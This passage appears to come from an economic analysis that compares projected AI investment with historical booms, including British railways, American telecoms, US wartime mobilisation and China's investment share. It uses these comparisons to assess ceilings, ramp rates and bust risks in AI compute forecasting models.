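The chance of a bust, p, is harder to set. Gildea's finding that three in four build-outs ended in a bust covers whole booms, so a modeller has to convert it into a yearly figure. If a boom lasts N years and the risk is the same in each, then:

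p = 1 − 0.25^(1/N)

This gives 29% a year for a four-year boom and 13% for a ten-year one. The size of the fall, d, is better known, because American telecom and British railway investment fell by 52% and 70% over three years. A modeller could spread the fall over several years instead of imposing it all at once, and would have to decide when investment recovers. The record gives little guidance on recovery, since Britain had another railway boom within two decades but American telecom spending never returned to its peak in dollars.

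### How long it takes to reach 7% and 24%

The five largest American spenders will invest roughly 0.7% of GWP in 2026. If the share doubled every year, it would pass 22% in 2031 and reach GATE's 24% soon afterwards. At the British ramp rate, the time needed is:

(24 − 0.7) ÷ 2.1 = 11 years

The table gives the years needed under other assumptions. The 0.6-point rate is how fast the five companies' spending has risen as a share of US GDP since 2023, and the 0.12-point rate comes from the telecom boom.

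| Path | Doubling every year | 2.1 points a year | 0.6 points a year | 0.12 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 0.7% to 7% | 3.3 | 3.0 | 10.5 | 53 |
| World, 0.7% to 24% | 5.1 | 11.1 | 39 | 194 |
| United States, 2.4% to 7% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 38 |

The American row starts from worldwide spending divided by US GDP. If we start from only the American part of that spending, which is 1.2% to 1.7% of GDP, reaching 7% at the British rate would take 2.5 to 2.8 years.

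At the British rate, AI spending would reach a 7% ceiling by about the end of the decade, so the ceiling would soon matter more than the yearly limit. The yearly limit matters a great deal on a path to 24%. That limit depends on which year one chooses as the start of the railway boom. Counting from 1843 lowers the British rate to 1.6 points a year and lengthens the path from eleven years to fifteen.

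A limit in percentage points does not slow a boom while it is still small. If the world share doubled every year, it would rise by 0.7 points in 2027 and 1.4 points in 2028, both within the British limit. The limit would first slow spending in 2029, when doubling would require a rise of 2.8 points. Adding the British ramp rate to a forecast based on company plans will therefore make no difference for two years. In GATE it would make a difference immediately, because the planner would otherwise spend far more from the start.

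If a modeller applied Wachter and Wachter's rule of closing a third of the gap to a target each year to the investment share, it would allow the share to rise much faster than it did in Britain. With a target of 24%, the share would rise by 7.8 points in the first year, nearly four times the British rate.

### Computing power after the share levels off

Spending buys more computing each year for three reasons: the investment share rises, GDP grows and chips improve. GATE starts with chips improving by 27.5% a year per dollar. If GDP grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, then:

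share doubling: 2 × 1.05 × 1.275 = 2.7 times as much computing bought each year

share flat: 1 × 1.05 × 1.275 = 1.34 times as much

The computing power bought each year would double about every eight months while the share was doubling, and every two years and five months once the share was flat. Growth in total computing power would slow more gradually, because the stock at the end of a boom is small compared with what companies are then buying. If the stock had been growing 2.7-fold a year, it would grow about 1.7-fold in the first year of a flat share, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.4-fold in the third.

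Limits on supply could produce a similar slowdown without any ceiling on spending. In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, growth in the world's AI computing slows from 3.4-fold a year historically to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. If that forecast is right, a spending ceiling based on the railways would have little additional effect, because companies couldn't buy enough chips at normal prices to reach it.

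Better software partly offsets any of these limits. GATE starts with software efficiency growing by 70% a year, and better software makes old chips more useful as well as new ones. With software included, purchases of effective compute grow about 4.6-fold a year while the share is doubling and 2.3-fold a year once it is flat. Cutting research budgets would have little effect on this growth at first, because research in GATE has steeply diminishing returns. Halving spending on hardware research would lower the starting rate of chip improvement from 27.5% to about 25% a year.

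Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which capped the cost of a single training run at 1% of US GDP, shows how a slowdown in spending growth affects forecast dates. According to Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, spending on the largest run in that forecast grows by 28% a year before the cap and 3% afterwards, while chips and algorithms keep improving. A 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would take about 15 years at the slower pace, only about a third longer than the 11 years it would take at the faster one.

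Slower growth in computing delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied the "time horizon", which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent completes at a given success rate. In their model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of computing used for research and training. Applying it to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028, they project that AI that completes month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that AI that completes them 80% of the time will be delayed by seven years.

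The dates are probably too late. METR, which created the measure, reported in November 2026 that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, down from seven months when Whitfill and colleagues wrote. The proportional relationship may still be useful, although it rests partly on tests of only two families of models. It also assumes that better algorithms require more computing for experiments. If AI systems could improve algorithms without that extra computing, a spending limit would delay progress much less.

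### What a bust does to the stock of chips

If companies stopped buying chips, GATE's 30% annual depreciation would shrink the stock to 49% of its original size in two years and 17% in five. Wachter and Wachter's 25% rate would leave 56% after two years. Railway track and buried fibre, by contrast, stayed usable for decades.

In past busts, however, investment fell but did not stop. The table shows how a stock of chips that had been growing 2.7-fold a year would change if investment fell each year as it did in British railways and American telecoms. Chips are assumed to keep improving by 27.5% a year, and the stock is indexed to 100 in the peak year of investment.

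| Path after the peak | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies stop buying | 70 | 49 | 34 |
| Spending falls as in British railways, 1847–50 | 141 | 167 | 162 |
| Spending falls as in American telecom, 2000–03 | 159 | 184 | 203 |
| Investment share stays flat | 169 | 251 | 353 |
| Investment share keeps doubling | 268 | 717 | 1,919 |

Even in a bust as severe as that of the British railways, the world's computing power would grow 62% in the three years after spending peaked. During such a rapid boom, the latest year's purchases make up about three-quarters of the stock, so companies can cut their purchases by more than half and still replace everything that wears out. If the bust came after the share had been flat for several years, the stock would grow only 17% in three years, because companies would own more old chips that needed replacing.

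Three years after a railway-sized bust, the stock of computing capacity would be less than half as large as under a flat investment share, and less than a tenth as large as under continued doubling. A forecast that assumed doubling would be badly wrong even though no computing capacity had disappeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may cut investment sharply if revenue disappoints. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then slow substantially, and progress would depend more on algorithms.

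Trained AI systems would survive a bust better than the chips. Training is paid for once and produces a file that its owner can copy cheaply. In GATE, the measure of the largest training run can only rise, and software improvements also remain. A bust in that model would reduce the number of digital workers if the stock of chips shrank, but AI could still do nearly all the tasks it had already learned. Trained systems and better algorithms are the closest equivalent to the railway track and buried fibre.

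The timing of a bust matters as well as its size, because a slow rise in investment gives a bust more time to interrupt it. If the yearly chance of a bust were 13%, the world would have a 66% chance of avoiding one for the three years investment takes to reach 7% of GWP at the British rate, but only a 22% chance of avoiding one for the eleven years it takes to reach 24%. At a yearly chance of 29%, those figures fall to 35% and 2%. Adding both a yearly limit and a chance of a bust to a model therefore makes investment far less likely to reach a quarter of world output than adding either alone.

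These chances assume that the risk is constant, but it probably rises as companies build further ahead of their customers and falls if revenue keeps up.

### Changing the ceiling, the ramp rate and GDP growth

Once the share is flat, a lower ceiling delays purchases of computing by only a few years. A ceiling of 24% allows 3.4 times as much spending as one of 7%, but with purchases growing 1.34-fold a year, the economy with the lower ceiling reaches the same level about four years later. If growth slowed to the 1.25-fold a year in Europe 2031, the lag would be five and a half years.

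How fast the world share rises matters most before it reaches either ceiling. If it rose by 2.1 percentage points a year, it would be 7% in 2029. At 0.6 points a year it would be only 2.5%, enough to buy a little over a third as much computing that year. If both paths had the same 7% ceiling, the slower one would catch up, but not until 2037.

A ceiling set as a share of GDP allows more spending when GDP grows faster. If GDP grew by 20% a year instead of 5%, purchases of computing would increase 1.53-fold each year instead of 1.34-fold, or 70-fold over ten years instead of 18-fold. AI itself could cause this growth, so a model with a ceiling can still have a feedback loop in which AI raises output and higher output pays for more AI.

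However, the feedback is too weak to replace a share that doubles. With a flat share, GDP would have to grow by 110% a year for purchases to increase 2.7-fold. Even GATE's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 would increase them only 1.57-fold.

### Published models with limits on spending

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model comes closest to combining these limits. After the model's "wake-up", world spending on computing grows by about 22% a year until it reaches 10% of world GDP. Davidson also caps spending on the largest training run at about 1% of world GDP and spending on hardware research at another 1%.

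Davidson averaged three rough ranges to get the 22%. The revenue of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, suggested 15 to 30% a year, munitions production in the Second World War suggested 20 to 30%, and the time needed to build a chip factory suggested 10 to 25%. The 10% ceiling is based on the roughly 60% of GDP that goes to wages rather than on historical data, with a large deduction, partly for the other costs of running AI systems. Davidson describes the section's estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

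If 3 percentage points of the 22% growth come from GDP, the share rises by about a fifth each year and would take about 14 years to go from 0.7% to 10%. The five companies' spending has grown much faster than that, by 69% in 2025 and a forecast 98% in 2026. This shows that a limit based on total production can be too strict for one fast-growing part of it. It doesn't refute Davidson's estimate, which covers all the world's chips and leaves out price rises. AI companies can also take factory capacity from other products, which the chip industry as a whole cannot do.

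Davidson's results also show that AI can progress very fast even when spending is capped. In the best-guess case, AI takes about 12 years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them if it contributes nothing to research or the economy. When AI automates part of chip research, software research and other work, the time falls to about five years. The simulations usually reach full automation of cognitive tasks before spending reaches the 10% ceiling, so the growth rate of spending limits progress more than the ceiling does.

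*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, does not limit investment. In its calibration, the world's installed computing doubles every six months. If GDP grows and chips improve as above, the investment share would have to triple every year. Starting from 0.7% of GWP, it would reach 3.6% by the end of the model's 18-month takeoff, a slightly slower rise than that of the British railways. After four years it would exceed half of GWP. The assumption is reasonable for the short period the model covers, but would be impossible over a decade.

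None of these models includes a chance of a bust, although investment can fall in Wachter and Wachter's model once companies finish expanding. GATE's developers list electricity supply and chip manufacturing capacity among the limits they would like to add. They also want a version with competing companies instead of a single planner, and that version could represent overbuilding.

### Which conclusions are delayed and which change

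In GATE, a lower investment share mainly delays the point at which AI automates most work. Automation in the model depends on the computing accumulated in the largest training run, so lower investment means that each automation threshold is reached later. The delay could become permanent only if chips and software stopped improving before computing reached the required level.

The model's prediction of faster economic growth also holds up fairly well when investment is lower. Potlogea and Ho ran GATE with weaker research incentives, uncertain investors and workers who could not move to new tasks. World output still grew by 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and by more than 30% around full automation. But with only the first two changes, AI investment in 2025 was still about twice the railway ceiling, so the test supports the general pattern but does not show that it would hold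 under a 7% limit.

Forecasts for the next few years change much more. GATE's rapid growth in 2027 depends on a jump in the investment share. The British limit would have held that jump to 2.1 percentage points in 2025. People would also consume more in the early years, because far less output would go into chips.

A permanent ceiling could change growth after full automation as well. In an ordinary growth model, a higher investment share eventually makes an economy richer but does not raise its growth rate forever, because extra machines add less and less when the number of workers is fixed. Under full automation, investment can supply the workers too. Suppose each dollar of AI capital then produces $5 of output a year and loses 30% of its value. Ignoring other capital and further improvements in chips, growth is:

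growth = investment share × 5 − 30%

Investing 7% of output gives growth of 5% a year, while investing 10% gives 20%. In such an economy, a ceiling on investment permanently lowers the growth rate instead of postponing the same growth. The exact numbers depend on the invented $5, but a small change in the ceiling has a large effect on growth whenever most investment goes into replacing worn-out chips.

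The possibility of a bust can also lower investment before any bust occurs. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a 50% chance of another productivity jump has the opposite effect, raising the capital companies want from about $1.7 trillion to $3.0 trillion before anyone knows whether the jump will come. Putting a 60% fall in productivity into the same formula reduces desired capital by about 9% if the yearly chance of the fall is 13%, and about 19% if it is 29%. The reduction would be larger for companies that could not resell unwanted chips. Even so, fear of a bust on this scale would explain very little of the 65-fold gap between GATE's investment for 2025 and what the five companies spent.

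## Could AI investment exceed the historical range?

AI investment could exceed the 7% of GDP that Britain spent on railways in 1847, because that figure is not a limit. In 1943 the United States put nearly 19% of its GDP into ships, aircraft, bases and other military assets. But the government directed that spending, and no private boom with reliable figures has exceeded the railways' share.

Treating about 7% as a ceiling for AI investment means assuming that past booms are the right comparison, that their peaks reflect limits of the whole economy and not just of railways or cables, and that those limits still hold.

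### AI could compete for wages

Past booms may be the wrong comparison because AI could earn far more than railways or fibre could. British railways carried goods for every industry, but they could earn only what customers would pay for transport, and their revenue in 1850 was about 2.4% of GDP. AI that replaces labour could earn some of what the world now spends on wages, which Potlogea and Ho put at about $50 trillion a year, or roughly half of world output. Partial automation could be enough for large gains. In their simulations, economic growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

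Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted something on a similar scale. Wachter and Wachter interpret his forecast as equivalent to adding 300 million workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is 22 times the AI sector's output at the end of 2027 in their model.

Their assumptions also suggest roughly how much investment such earnings could support. At their 25% depreciation rate, a company that invests $1 a year only to replace what wears out owns $4 of capital. To cover depreciation and their 15% required return, that capital has to earn 40% a year, or $1.60, after electricity, staff and other running costs. The table applies this ratio to the whole world, with GWP at about $104 trillion.

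| Yearly AI investment | Share of GWP (%) | Yearly income needed ($ trillion) | Income as a share of world wages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.75 trillion (five companies, 2026) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2 |
| $7.3 trillion (British railway peak) | 7 | 11.7 | 23 |
| $25 trillion (GATE's default for 2025) | 24 | 40 | 80 |

If AI companies earned a quarter of what the world now pays its workers, they could afford to invest at the railways' peak rate indefinitely. They could exceed that rate for a few years by investing ahead of their income, as railway companies did. AI might also create new output, so the companies' earnings would not have to come entirely from existing wages.

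However, investors have to expect to capture these gains, and competition could pass most of them on to customers. Suppose AI did all the work that now costs $50 trillion a year, but competition between AI companies pushed the price down to a tenth of the wages it replaced. The companies would take in $5 trillion a year, which would support at most $3.1 trillion of investment, or 3% of GWP. AI could then transform the economy while investment stayed within the historical range. Falling fibre prices similarly benefited customers at the expense of the companies that had built the networks.

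Past investors also expected exceptional gains. Railway shareholders in 1845 hoped for dividends of 10% but received an average of 2.8% in the following decade. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will earn what its investors hope, but a weaker reason to expect spending to peak at a low level, because investors spend according to what they believe. If most of them came to believe that AI would soon do a quarter of the world's work, spending could pass 7% even if they were wrong. Experts are still far from agreeing on this. Potlogea and Ho contrast their own results with the view of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years.

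If AI succeeds, it can also hold down the investment share by raising GDP. In Wachter and Wachter's most optimistic scenario, AI investment settles at $3.2 trillion a year, but GDP ends up 58% above its pre-boom level, so the investment is about 7% of GDP. The share would be higher while companies were still expanding.

### The American war economy

The railway peak may reflect how many railways Britain wanted rather than how much it could invest. By 1847 Parliament was approving far fewer lines, and companies later abandoned about half of the mileage it had authorised. But the wider economy also showed signs of strain. Credit was tight, and many shareholders struggled to pay the instalments due on their shares. One boom isn't enough to separate these explanations, so it helps to look at cases in which a country redirected a larger share of its output.

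The Second World War is the most extreme American case. The table gives defence spending, and the part of it that went into fixed assets, as shares of GDP. The defence spending figures come from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment* (2025), the fixed asset figures from the bureau's *Gross government fixed investment* (2026), and the GDP figures from DBnomics' *Gross domestic product*. Private investment comes from the bureau's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025).

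| Year | All defence spending (% of GDP) | Defence investment (% of GDP) | Private investment (% of GDP) | Defence and private investment (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| 1941 | 11.9 | 5.7 | 15.0 | 20.7 |
| 1942 | 32.2 | 15.9 | 7.1 | 23.0 |
| 1943 | 42.7 | 18.8 | 3.6 | 22.4 |
| 1944 | 43.3 | 16.4 | 4.1 | 20.5 |
| 1945 | 37.2 | 10.5 | 5.4 | 15.9 |
| 1946 | 12.3 | 1.2 | 14.6 | 15.8 |

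Defence investment, although it consisted largely of weapons, is a better comparison with AI capex than total defence spending, the figure people usually quote when they compare AI with the war. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) puts the total above 40% of GDP in both 1943 and 1944, but much of that money paid, fed and supplied the armed forces, which grew from fewer than 500,000 people to 12 million. Defence investment alone peaked at a share of GDP about two and a half times the British railway peak. That share rose by 6 percentage points a year between 1940 and 1943, nearly three times as fast as the railways' share did. An industrial economy can therefore redirect far more of its resources, and much faster, than it has in any private boom.

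Most of the increase replaced other investment. Between 1941 and 1943, defence investment rose by 13 percentage points of GDP while private investment fell by more than 11. Together they never exceeded 23% of GDP, slightly less than GATE's planner would have spent on AI alone in 2025.

During the Second World War, the US government used methods that are unavailable to private investors. According to the historian Tassava, car companies resisted switching to military production because they feared losing customers to rivals that kept making cars, and they did not fully convert until 1942. From late that year, the War Production Board decided which manufacturers received steel, aluminium and copper, while other federal agencies controlled prices and wages. The number of federal taxpayers grew more than tenfold between 1939 and 1945, to 43 million, and the public bought more than $185 billion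 of war bonds. The country also had spare workers at the start, and unemployment fell from 14.6% of the labour force in 1940 to 1.2% in 1944.

Even so, the military wanted more than the economy could supply. In late 1942 Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, persuaded the army and navy to reduce their plans for 1943. He argued that all-out production for war would damage the country's ability to keep producing in later years.

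The speed of the wartime build-up also appears to have reduced productivity. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), Field estimates that the output manufacturers got from a given amount of labour and capital fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, and by 1.4% a year, or about 9% in total, between 1941 and 1948. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), Field blames sudden changes in what factories had to make, and describes shortages, hoarding of materials and stop-start production. The wartime estimates are uncertain because many weapons had no market price, and the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced that productivity fell.

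An AI boom would not require such an abrupt change of products, since chipmakers would mostly make more of what they already make. The wartime losses are still evidence that rapid expansion wastes resources. They are better evidence for including an adjustment cost in a model than for a fixed ceiling.

The war is therefore strong evidence against a physical limit at 7% of GDP but weak evidence about what private companies will do. It would become more relevant if a government decided that AI was a military necessity and took control of chips, electricity and savings. Such a programme could also end abruptly, as it did in the United States, where defence investment fell by 93% between 1943 and 1946.

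### China's 40% of GDP

China has kept its investment share high for much longer, and in peacetime. The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) puts total investment, including inventories, at 42.7% of GDP in 2021, 40.6% in 2024 and an estimated 38.8% in 2025. The share peaked at 46.6% in 2011, according to CEIC's *China Investment*.

These figures add together housing, roads, power stations and factories in every industry. Property is such a large part of the total that its weakness was the main reason fixed-asset investment fell by 3.8% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 3.8 pct in 2025* (2026). A country that builds many different things can draw on many kinds of workers, materials and suppliers, whereas AI investment needs advanced chips, memory and electrical equipment from a much narrower group of companies. China's total,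 like America's, is therefore not a precedent for investment in a single technology.

It does show how much a large economy can save. Private investment in the United States, apart from computers, communications equipment and data centres, is about 16% of GDP. If Americans invested 40% of GDP and kept that 16% unchanged, up to 24% would remain for AI and public investment. An enormous AI boom is therefore arithmetically possible, at least for one country.

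American private investment has stayed between 13% and 21% of GDP in every year since 1946. To reach 40%, Americans would have to consume much less of their income or borrow heavily from abroad, and the world as a whole cannot do the latter. China's investment share took 49 years to rise from 15.4% in 1962, the lowest figure in CEIC's data, to its peak, an average increase of about 0.6 percentage points a year.

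State direction mattered in China too, but the IMF links state-led investment, much of it financed with debt, to weaker productivity and excess supply in some industries. China is evidence that a government can keep total investment far above the level private savers usually choose, though returns may suffer.

### Richer economies, slower supply chains

Some limits on investment have loosened since the 1840s. Victorian families spent much of their income on necessities, whereas people in a rich country today could cut back on cars and holidays. Companies can also buy equipment from factories around the world and raise money from more sources. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion that hyperscalers' additional computing needs will cost between 2025 and 2028. Spending can therefore exceed what the technology companies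 earn.

Greater wealth makes it easier to invest a larger share of income, but Americans have not chosen to invest a much larger share as they have grown richer. Private investment was 16.4% of GDP in 1929 and 18.0% in 2024, although the country was several times richer per person by then. Britain was already investing nearly 15% at the height of the railway boom.

Other limits have become tighter. A railway contractor could hire farm labourers and teach them to dig within weeks, but a chip factory typically takes about two years to build and start production, and needs machines that few companies can make. Electricity often takes longer. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that securing grid capacity, transmission access and permits can take several years, making power the main constraint in many places. A 200-megawatt campus uses as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. At that rate,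 the 200 gigawatts of possible new capacity in his March projection would use as much electricity as 150 to 200 million homes, at least as many as the United States has.

Like GATE's adjustment cost, these bottlenecks limit computing power more than they limit spending. If chip output can grow by only 30% in a year but buyers bid prices up by 50%, spending on chips almost doubles. So a shortage can raise the investment share for a while. Spending falls once companies stop ordering chips because they can't get the electricity or buildings to use more of them.

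These changes probably make a share above 7% easier for the United States to reach than it was for Victorian Britain, because Americans can import so much of the equipment. Matching the railways' ramp rate looks harder for the world as a whole, which has to make all the chips itself and fund the investment from its own savings.

### A past peak is not a target

The opposite mistake is to assume that AI investment will climb until it matches the railroads. The investor Tunguz calculates that AI spending would have to reach $2.1 trillion a year by 2030 to equal 6% of American GDP, his figure for the railroads' peak. This helps convey the size of the railroad boom. Tunguz does not present it as a forecast, but a reader could easily take it as one, especially in a ranking that places AI below the railroads and apparently rising.

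An investment boom won't necessarily grow as large as an earlier one. Electricity changed factories and homes at least as much as railways changed travel, yet American utilities never spent more than about 1% of GDP on new plant in a year. Telecom investment peaked at about 1.2% of GDP. Railways are the best-known comparison partly because their boom was so large, so relying on them introduces selection bias. If the AI boom were more like a typical boom than the largest one, AI investment as a share of American GDP would already be near its peak.

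The investment a technology needs also depends on its cost. Cheaper computing can increase spending if customers use much more of it, but reduce spending if they soon have enough. Wachter and Wachter's scenarios vary widely. With no further productivity jump, AI investment eventually falls to $441 billion a year, below the five companies' forecast spending for 2026. A model that assumed a climb to 6% or 7% would exclude that outcome.

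### Evidence that AI has left the range

The table compares AI investment in the United States with the British railway boom of the 1840s, which set the record for a new technology on all four measures. The AI figures use the US portion of the five companies' capex and include forecasts for 2026.

| Measure | British railways | AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share of GDP in one year | 7.3% (1847) | 1.2–1.7% (2026) |
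| Average share over five years | 5.0% (1845–49) | 0.6–0.8% (2022–26) |
| Largest rise in one year | 2.8 points (1846) | 0.6–0.8 points (2026) |
| Share of total investment | 50% (1847) | 7–10% (2026) |

At current GDP, companies would have to spend about $2.4 trillion on AI in the United States in one year to pass the railways' peak share. To break the record for fastest growth, they would have to increase their yearly U.S. spending by more than $900 billion. The forecasts for 2027 imply a U.S. increase of about a quarter of that or less.

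The earliest evidence could come from the speed of growth, because AI investment's share of GDP might rise by more than 2.8 points in a year while still well below 7%. One such year could reflect a jump in chip prices or a few very large projects, but two or three in a row would be hard to reconcile with any earlier private boom. A rise that came mostly from falling GDP, as American utilities' did in 1930, would not count as evidence.

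Announced projects would not count as evidence that AI investment had exceeded the historical range, because railway promoters announced several times more than they built. The hyperscalers' worldwide capex divided by American GDP would not count either, because that ratio could reach 7% while spending inside the United States was only 3.5% to 5% of GDP. AI investment above 7% of gross world product would be much more surprising than the same share of American GDP, since the average economy would have to match what Britain managed for a single year.

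Total investment would help show whether the economy's limits had moved. If AI spending rose mainly because companies built fewer offices and homes, the country would be dividing its usual savings differently, much as it did during the war. If other investment held steady, private investment would exceed 20.5% of GDP, the highest share in any year since 1929.

If the labour-replacement argument is right, AI companies' income should rise while employers spend a falling share of GDP on wages. To sustain investment at the railways' peak share, AI companies operating in the United States would need to earn nearly 12% of GDP after running costs, based on Wachter and Wachter's figures for returns and depreciation. If their income grew towards that level while the wage share fell, investors would have a reason to keep spending that railway and fibre companies never had. If investment passed 7% without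 that income, it would exceed the historical range but still depend, as railway investment did in 1847, on customers who had yet to appear.
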